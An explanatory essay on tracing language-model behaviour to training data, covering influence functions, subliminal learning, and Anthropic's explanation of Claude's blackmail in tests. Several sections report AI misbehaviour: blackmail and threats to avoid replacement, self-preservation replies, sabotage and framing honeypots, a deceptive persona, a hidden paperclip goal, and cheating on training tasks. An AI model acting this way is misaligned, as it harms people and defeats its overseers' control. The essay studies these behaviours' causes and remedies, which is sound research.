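Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, trained to be as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², the θ that minimises the total loss is the mean, 4. How much of that value is due to the 10?

The gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1. The behaviour in question is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. Removing one example of four means ε = −1/4, and the formula gives

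change in θ ≈ −(−1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

So the influence estimate for the model trained without the 10 is 2.5, whereas retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

We can see where the missing half went, because this model is simple enough to solve exactly for any ε:

θ*(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

At ε = 0 this curve has a slope of 6. The influence function extends that slope in a straight line to ε = −1/4, while the true curve bends away. They differ because the formula uses the Hessian from the full dataset. Removing the 10 leaves three examples and lowers the Hessian to 3/4, so the same pull moves θ by 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2. The line stays closer to the curve for smaller changes. If the 10 counts for half as much, the estimate is 3.25 and the true value is about 3.14.

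For a mean, removing a share p of the data makes the estimate fall short by that same share. The error is a quarter here, a fifth if we remove 20% of a large dataset, and negligible if we remove one example in a million.

Neural networks pose more serious problems. Unlike the mean, which has one best value that we know we have found, a large network usually has many settings of the weights that fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, and the derivation no longer holds. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian also has a billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which takes less computation, and they acknowledge that they also changed the question. Their scores estimate how the finished model would shift if someone nudged it towards a document while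 penalising any departure from its present outputs and weights. They expect this to miss some of what happens in real training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and got poor results in most settings. They partly blame the approximations the method uses, but their more basic objection is that a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

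### This run or the average run

The question "What would have happened without these examples?" is also ambiguous. The company that trained twenty models, differing only in their seeds, and released run 7 could be asking how new models would behave, on average, if it trained them without the examples, or how run 7 itself would have turned out. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Don't Just “Fix it in Post”* that data that come later in training have more influence on the result. An example that came near the end of run 7 may therefore have mattered a good deal to run 7 but matter little on average, because in most reshuffled runs it would come earlier. They add that published work often confuses the two questions.

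Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the difference as a sum. When a method predicts what a retrained model will do, and training is partly random, then

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

Better attribution can shrink the first term but not the second, since two runs on identical data differ for reasons other than the data. If we fix the starting weights and the data order, the second term is zero and every remaining difference in outcome comes from the change of data. We should fix both if we want to know why a particular released model has a habit. To choose data for the next model, we should use the average across runs instead. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that even then, the examples that most influenced the old model aren't necessarily the best ones for training the new one.

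With the run fixed, Ilyas and Engstrom could compute the influence function exactly. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards from the last training step to the first, calculating at each step how giving an example slightly more or less weight would have changed the final result. To test it, they removed a random 1% of the data, retrained the model, and compared its real loss on a test item with the predicted loss, repeating this for many random subsets. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights that they fine-tuned on instructions, the predicted and real losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 (a perfect match in order would be 1). Existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 with MAGIC and 0.25 with existing methods.

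This is very strong evidence that influence functions can work on neural networks when computed properly, and it suggests that much of the earlier trouble came from the approximations. The predictions get worse as the share of removed data rises to 20%, much as they did for the mean of four numbers. The amount of computation is a harder limit, because explaining each behaviour takes about three to five times as much computing as the original training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shares that computation across behaviours by measuring combinations of them and reconstructing the separate scores, but the language model it tests has only 92 million weights. For the pretraining of a large model, the approximate methods are still the practical choice.

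### What attribution has found in language models

Grosse and colleagues applied their approximation to models with up to 52 billion weights. One output they examined was an AI assistant's reply, when told it would be shut down, that it would prefer to go on existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little else to do with it; one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that such replies imitate stories instead of reflecting a plan. They also found that influence was spread over many documents,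 which is evidence against the idea that models typically reproduce a handful of them.

The examples are suggestive, but the authors checked their scores only against the substitute question described above and searched only part of the pretraining text.

Ruis and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to ask whether models look up answers to mathematical problems or work them out. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple reasoning problems. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning problems, it appeared 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger.

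Documents that demonstrated a method did rank highly. For questions about the slope of a line, documents giving the procedure in code or mathematics reached the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. If this is right, the training data behind a correct fact is a fairly small set of documents that state it, while the data behind a correct calculation is a broad class of documents that show how to do that kind of calculation.

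Unlike Grosse and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues tested their ranking by retraining a model. They removed the highest-ranked examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-weight model, trained it again, and found that its accuracy fell significantly further than when they removed the same number at random. This supports the ranking as a whole, but only for fine-tuning, whereas their conclusions are about pretraining. They also ranked only a sample of 5 million documents, so the model might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely, because many of the intermediate answers were in the sample but ranked low.

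Those answers may also have ranked low because attribution methods can miss source documents when many of them state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the true sources are known. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Only the documents that stated a fact could have taught it, so a good attribution method should rank them first. When one document stated each fact, a leading method called TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time. When fifty differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, although the invented names made the documents easy to find that way.

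Much of the failure came from the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore has almost no gradient, even if it is the word that states the fact. Yu and colleagues replaced this loss with −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient has no such factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the two changes raised recovery of true sources by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also helped on an older benchmark that tests rankings by retraining.

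A model that can multiply will predict the "21" in "3 × 7 = 21" with near certainty, so documents containing that line could receive low scores at that token even if the model learned the answer from them. Ruis and colleagues' finding that answers seldom rank highly is therefore weaker evidence against lookup than it seems. Their other finding, that the same documents influence many slope questions, is harder to explain away, particularly because they mostly didn't find this pattern in control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

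Researchers can also estimate the influence of training data on a single component inside a model, as Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) do in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. Influence scores need checking whether they are for a component or a whole model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies have found that these estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that because methods differ, a person acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make. A ranking is best treated as a list of candidates to test. Repeating a fine-tuning run without the top few hundred examples, and again without a random few hundred for comparison, is often practical even when a full test is not.

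### Is it all in the dataset?

Attribution divides the credit for a behaviour among training examples. Betker, who had then been at OpenAI for almost a year, went further and gave the data all the credit in a short blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). Betker had trained many image and text generators and noticed that very different network designs, trained on the same pictures, ended up producing the same pictures. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and so does not depend on its architecture, settings or optimiser.

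Betker's post gives no measurements, and its claim covers only models that have enough weights and train for long enough. Zhao and colleagues stopped a goblin habit from spreading by changing the loss without changing the examples, which refutes the claim if that condition is dropped. But they fine-tuned a small model only briefly, so Betker could reply that it had not yet converged on its dataset.

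*Subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a harder case for both sides. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student now sometimes says "cat".

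This result seems to support Betker strongly. Only data passed from teacher to student, and differences in that data too faint for a reader to notice changed the student's behaviour. The numbers also meet the definition of a data cause, since students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher don't acquire the preference.

However, the same numbers have much less effect on a different student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters in words, and the students trained on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student that started as the same model as the teacher got better at counting letters. A student from another family scored 9.5%, close to its control's 9.3%,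 although direct training on letter counting brought that model to 80.9%.

A defender of Betker's view could also reply that Qwen and OLMo differ in their pretraining data, which could still explain the result. Ruling that out requires models trained on the same text from different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used such models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They took versions of Pythia, an open model with 160 million weights, and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student.

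| What teacher and student had in common, besides the pretraining text | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the bottom row is above chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, as many had supposed it did. But a shared starting point makes an enormous difference, even though every model in the table trained on the same pretraining text. The starting weights and the order of the data therefore help to determine what a student learns from the numbers. This is a direct counterexample to "nothing else", although it concerns small models and trivial preferences, and some of the clearest transfer between different models came only after long training that also damaged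 the student's command of language.

Cloud and colleagues offered a theory of why the starting point matters. The teacher is the base model plus a small change, and that change affects all its outputs, including the numbers. When a student starts from the same weights and learns to reproduce those outputs, its weights tend to move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did, so it also acquires the preference for cats. In a network with other starting weights, the change that best reproduces the numbers may be unrelated to cats. The theory fits the table well, but it fits less well with another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, in which students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token instead of from its chosen numbers. In that experiment, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. However, those probabilities also cover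 animal names, and transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left the names out.

The student's training method matters as well as its starting point. Most of these experiments use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. The *rank* is the number of independent directions that the addition can use. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) gave the same 25,800 number sequences to students that differed only in how they were trained. After full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change, a Qwen model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. After LoRA with a rank of 1, it did so 87% of the time. Nief and colleagues had found the effect strongest at intermediate ranks and absent in full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues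 show that this peak disappears when the size of the training steps is tuned separately for each rank, and that other ways of restraining the student, such as a penalty on large changes, also strengthen the effect. They argue that a restrained student can't memorise the lists, so it learns a simpler change that fits them all, and this change also makes it favour cats.

Results with more data partly support Betker. When trained on 500,000 different sequences instead of 25,800, Feng and colleagues' students acquired the preference strongly at every rank tested and in full fine-tuning. The differences due to training method therefore shrank as the data grew, as we would expect from Betker's condition. Repeating a small dataset forty times did not have the same effect. A large enough dataset may leave so few good solutions that most training methods find the same one, while method and starting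 point may matter more where the data allow several. If so, Betker was roughly right about what pictures of dogs look like but wrong about traits that the data barely constrain. Nobody has shown that more data would also close the gap between models with different starting weights.

Subliminal learning also changes what it means to trace a behaviour to data, because the cause is a statistical property of the whole dataset. A keyword search, which worked well on Yu and colleagues' invented facts, would find no documents about cats. Tang and colleagues isolated part of the statistical property by drawing new numbers at random, with the same frequencies as the biased teacher's but in no meaningful order. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises other work that traces most of the effect to a few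 positions in each list where teachers with different preferences would have continued differently. Finding those positions requires access to the teachers as well as the text.

Even a test for the right property can miss it, because the property may appear only in some conversations. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At one rank, the fine-tuned model named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. Someone who tested it only with the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the numbers had no effect. Feng and colleagues recommend that people who audit machine-written training data ask how a developer intends to use the data, because a dataset that is harmless in one training run can pass on a preference in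 another.

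## What would show that a body of text caused a behaviour?

Attribution starts from a behaviour and searches the training data for its sources. People can also start from a body of text they already suspect and argue that it caused the behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in May 2026 when it explained why Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. It wrote on X that the "original source" was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*). If Anthropic is right, this text is a data cause of the blackmail, and Claude would have blackmailed people less often without it.

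### The blackmail test

In the test, as Fortune (2025) described it, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could read its email. The emails showed that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. They left it only two real options, accepting replacement or threatening to expose the affair. Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

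*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical version of that post, considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake. The behaviour might have been a side effect of other training, such as training in practical skills. Or the safety training might not have covered some situations, leaving the model to fall back on expectations from pretraining.

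They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, in which the model only talks to a user, but in the blackmail test it acted on its own and used tools. They think the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, and that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

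Anthropic's explanation is that safety training left a gap and that text about evil AI filled it. The experiments mostly concern the first claim.

### What the experiments found

Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour with three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to reach its goal by harmful means. One was the blackmail test, and the others gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

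Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. This lowered the rate at which the model gave in only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open and oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts was more likely to discuss its ethics and values instead of just ignoring the temptation, and the rate after training fell to about 3%.

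A quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, did as well with only 3 million tokens. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution* (a document describing how Claude should think and behave).

Other experiments used text that resembled pretraining data. A model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't written to be about blackmail, and many described only ordinary, difficult conversations. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

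The researchers also changed the AI's name in the sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave it a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

### Which explanations the results count against

If the harmlessness training had been rewarding blackmail, more of it should have produced more blackmail. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly before levelling off. This is good evidence that mistaken rewards did not cause the blackmail, at least in the part of the training that Anthropic reproduced.

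It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the behaviour is a side effect of other training. The reinforcement learning in these experiments used exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show what large amounts of training in coding or other skills would do. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) shows that such side effects can occur in another model. After Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, was fine-tuned on artificial records of an AI using tools, it leaked confidential information more often in similar tests, and filtering the training records hardly helped. Blackmail also rose but stayed below 3%, far too low to explain 96%.

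The evidence for the gap is better. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to some of the chat exercises, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools. The experiment with names also fits, because it suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the name "Claude".

But a model can behave well in chats and badly with tools for other reasons. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, of a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After standard safety training, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when acting on its own. Claude showed the same pattern, but in this model reinforcement learning had triggered the misbehaviour.

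The gap explains why Claude blackmailed people when acting on its own but behaved well in chats. It doesn't explain why a model without relevant safety training would blackmail someone rather than accept being replaced. Anthropic's statement about evil AI was meant to answer that question.

### A cure does not reveal the cause

Aspirin relieves headaches, but nobody gets a headache from a lack of aspirin. Stories about good AIs could likewise teach a model to behave well even if stories about bad ones had done it no harm. The difficulty is easy to see if we set out the comparisons that would be needed:

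| | No good documents added | Good documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Text about evil AI present | 65% blackmail | 19% blackmail |
| Text about evil AI removed | not tested | not tested |

Anthropic's statement is about the difference between the two rows in the left-hand column, but its researchers measured the difference between the two columns in the top row.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' study has a real example of the problem. The model's wider misbehaviour depended on both pretraining, which led it to associate cheating with being bad, and reinforcement learning, which led it to cheat. The researchers stopped the wider misbehaviour with documents written like pretraining text, which broke the association. Someone who looked only at that fix would have blamed pretraining and missed the role of reinforcement learning.

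The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (hyperstition is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about) objects that the research seems only vaguely related to the claim. That is a little harsh, because the result does count somewhat in the claim's favour. If stories about AI had made no difference to the blackmail rate, the claim would have been much harder to defend.

But this evidence supports several rival explanations equally well. Pretraining text is also full of people who blackmail each other, employees who fight to keep their jobs, and thrillers in which an affair mentioned early on becomes important later. A model that had learned from any of these might blackmail the engineer, and good stories might still stop it from doing so. Grosse and colleagues found that the two texts with the most influence on a model's reply about being shut down were one about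 a machine and one about a man.

For the experiment with stories alone, Kutasov and colleagues compared the model with one that had skipped the stage. A better comparison would have been with a model trained on equally long stories about admirable people, or about AIs facing no moral choice. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

The behaviour was also widespread, which is some evidence that text caused it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's original account, in which 16 models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail or other harmful acts. A mistake in Anthropic's rewards would not explain the behaviour of other companies' models, but internet text that all the models trained on might. However, the developers also use similar training methods, and the same researchers designed the scenarios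 for every model.

### When the behaviour identifies the text

Sometimes a behaviour is so specific that it points to its source. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models, which describes an early version of Opus 4 that sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's own research papers. It did so in response to prompts from the paper, and transcripts that Anthropic had published from the research had probably ended up in the training data. Anthropic largely removed the problem by training Opus 4 to answer those prompts as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. The company also began adding machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude them from future training data.

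In another example, from *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) made Claude Opus 4 begin its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, without specifying the goal. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and it is very hard to see how anything in Claude's later training could have rewarded that answer.

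Blackmail is much less distinctive. People in stories have long threatened to reveal affairs, so we can't tell from the act alone whether the model learned it from fictional machines or fictional people.

### Changing the text itself

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out material about AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating text from the rest. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for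 one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. The bad action was always one that would help an AI with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They had written the extra documents around 2,671 of these questions and kept another 1,503 aside, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

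| Text about AI in the training data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

The effect of filtering is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. With most text about AI removed, the model chose badly less often on both sets of questions. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show that portrayals of *evil* AI were responsible. Adding examples of bad AIs was a more specific test, but it raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 points on the questions the examples covered and had no effect on the others. Perhaps the web already contains so much of this material that a little more adds nothing. Since Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, the 6-point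 difference might be partly luck.

Another model, trained with AI text filtered out and good examples added, did about as well as the model trained on good examples and ordinary text. Adding good examples worked about as well when most of the suspected cause was missing, so we can't tell from its success whether the cause was there.

The researchers then gave all four main models the same further training as chat assistants. When asked to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples. But the model given extra bad examples now did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest, based on earlier work, that training may more easily remove bad behaviour from a model that has learned to represent it clearly. The effect of bad examples did persist after the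 chat training in some versions where the researchers added them only near the end of pretraining.

These models were too weak for a test like the one Opus 4 faced. They picked between two written options instead, and their later training didn't include the kinds of reinforcement learning that companies now use. The study makes it plausible that text about AI affects how AIs behave, but it can't show how much of Claude's blackmail to attribute to such text.

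### The persona selection model

The *persona selection model* is an attempt to explain why training on text about a fictional machine would change what a real one does. Marks and colleagues set it out in February 2026 and said the idea was not original. To predict text, a language model has to predict what many kinds of people and characters would write, so during pretraining it learns to imitate them. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have given that answer. Since the Assistant is an AI, the model also draws on the AIs described in its training data, and many of those, like HAL 9000, set a bad example.

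We can write this as a rule for updating probabilities:

P(character | training examples) ∝ P(character) × P(training examples | character)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Pretraining supplies the first term on the right, and later training supplies the examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining favours one AI character over another by 4 to 1. The first always behaves well, while the second is polite in chats but fights any attempt to replace it. Both would behave the same way in ordinary chats, so training on those chats leaves the odds at 4 to 1, a 20% chance of the second character. If more text about evil AI had lowered the starting odds to 2 to 1, that chance would be 33%.

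If training then adds examples of an AI accepting its replacement, and the well-behaved character is 100 times as likely as the bad one to produce them, the odds in its favour rise to 400 to 1, or 200 to 1 with the extra text. The chance of the bad character is then half a percent at most. So the argument that later training swamps anything a model read in pretraining holds where the later examples distinguish between the characters, but ordinary chats may not.

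The rule fits Anthropic's account of the gap very well, but not all of Tice and colleagues' results. Under the rule, more text about bad AIs should never make the trained Assistant better, but in one of their comparisons it did. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that such text makes the trained Assistant worse, but it did so only in some versions of the experiment.

Later work supports parts of the theory. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined versions of the open model OLMo 3 saved at 17 points in its pretraining. Directions in the model's activity that correspond to character traits, such as being evil, appeared early and stayed stable. We would expect this if models learn characters before anyone trains them as assistants.

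Other evidence suggests that later training does more than select a character. If it only selected one, the Assistant's preferences should affect what the Assistant says but not how the model predicts the *user's* words. Marks and colleagues had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a coin toss that decided whether the Assistant would get a harmful or a harmless task. The pretrained model treated the coin as fair, but the finished model gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless task. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for the same bias in OLMo 3, which its developers had trained in two ways. The bias appeared in one version after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but at no stage of the other version's training. The Assistant's preferences can therefore affect how a model predicts the user's words, but whether they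 do depends on the training.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a problem for the claim about evil AI in particular. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human advisers. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. No AI appeared in any of the stories, and in preliminary tests stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about people.

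Whether the character behaved like the Assistant did matter. The researchers trained another model on stories in which helpful characters and dismissive ones each had an odd habit, such as talking about bees or crows. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A villainous AI in a story may therefore influence Claude less than a courteous human adviser with a nasty streak, even though Claude is also an AI. However, a prompt that made the model dismissive brought out the dismissive characters' habit instead, so the blackmail scenario might bring out the behaviour of characters that Claude normally doesn't resemble.

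### A direct test

To test Anthropic's statement directly, researchers would pretrain four versions of one model from the same starting weights. They would train the first on the full dataset. For the second, they would replace text about evil, self-preserving AIs with similar text about AIs that are neither. For the third, they would keep the text about evil AIs but remove text about human blackmailers and employees who will do anything to keep their jobs. For the fourth, they would remove both the AI text and the human text. They would then give each version the same safety training as Claude 4, including its gap, and run the blackmail test on it many times. Repeating the experiment with other starting weights would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

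If Anthropic is right that text about evil AIs causes the blackmail, the version trained without that text should blackmail people clearly less often than the version trained on everything. If removing the human stories lowers the rate just as much, text about AI has no special role. If the rate falls only when both are removed, either kind of text is enough by itself to cause the behaviour.

Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, for a model far smaller than Claude. A test that needs less computing would take one pretrained model and give separate copies extra training on stories about evil AIs, stories about human blackmailers, and stories about neither. Kutasov and colleagues describe only stories about AIs that behave well, but the same method could produce the other kinds. This test would show which kinds of story can lead a model to blackmail,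 but not which ones did so in Claude's case, because that also depends on how much of each kind was in Claude's training data.

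## What does an internal mechanism explain?

Retraining a model without a body of text can show that the text made blackmail more likely, but not what happens inside the model between reading the emails and writing the threat. Many philosophers of biology think a behaviour remains unexplained until someone describes what happens inside the system that produces it.

### Parts and wholes

*Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) defines a mechanism as "entities and activities organized such that they exhibit a phenomenon". Its example is the eye. A lens focuses light onto the retina, where cells change their electrical state according to the light that reaches them, producing a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, what each of them does, and how their arrangement produces the behaviour. Each cell is also a mechanism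 made of smaller parts, so the same kind of explanation applies to it.

Craver proposed a test, *mutual manipulability*, for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, sets out its two conditions:

- Changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole.
- Changing the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does.

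Neuroscientists test the first condition by damaging or stimulating a region of the brain and watching what the animal does. They test the second by giving someone a task in a scanner and seeing where blood flow changes. With a language model, researchers can switch off a component and see whether the output changes, or change the prompt and see whether the component's activity changes.

Causes don't usually work in both directions like this. The sun's height determines the length of a shadow, but lengthening the shadow doesn't move the sun. Craver and Bechtel give this as one reason to say that parts make up a whole, as pistons help make up an engine, rather than cause what it does.

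If a component becomes active whenever Texas comes up, but nothing later in the network uses it, it meets only the second condition. A component that keeps the network's activity within a workable range may meet only the first. Removing it would ruin every answer, including those about Texas, but its activity might be the same whatever the question.

### How researchers trace a circuit

Each layer of a typical language model has two main components. *Attention* moves information from one token's position to another, and a set of *neurons*, each of which computes a single number, processes the information at each position. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that begins by replacing them:

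1. Train a second network to reproduce what the neurons contribute, using far more units but with only a few active at once. These units are the *features*. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest version had 30 million, of which about 235 were active for each token.
2. Run a prompt, note which features are active, and label each one by looking at other texts that activate it.
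3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one.
4. Discard the features that have little influence on the output, and group similar ones together.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or add features there, and check whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

The third step is a multiplication followed by a sum:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

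input to the later feature = sum of all contributions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature that promotes the names of capitals has an activity of 3 and a connection of 1 to the same "Austin" feature. Together they contribute 2 + 3 = 5. If the "Austin" feature activates only when its total input is above 4, it needs both contributions.

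In the last step, researchers can use *ablation*, which removes a part's activity, or *patching*, which replaces it with activity from another run, as Zhao and colleagues did with their goblin-trained models. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the part, but it can miss a part that has a backup and can push the network into a state it never normally reaches. Patching uses activity that did occur in another run, and it can show what information a part carries as well as whether it matters.

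### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer either by inferring that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by memorising the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

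In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Both routes led to features that promote "Austin". The researchers suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

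They also tried to change the state. They ran the same text with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas text, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although those that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

The swap satisfies the first condition of mutual manipulability, and the comparison between Dallas and Oakland satisfies the second. The swap is also stronger evidence than the test requires, because almost any damage might have stopped the model from answering "Austin", but it is hard to see why this change would produce the capital of California unless later parts of the model were using those features to identify the state.

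However, the trace also contained direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features. The model therefore seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut, and the swap doesn't show how much each normally contributes. When the researchers suppressed features, they set them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is a stronger change than setting them to zero. A strong enough intervention on one route may override another that matters a good deal in ordinary use.

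### What a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

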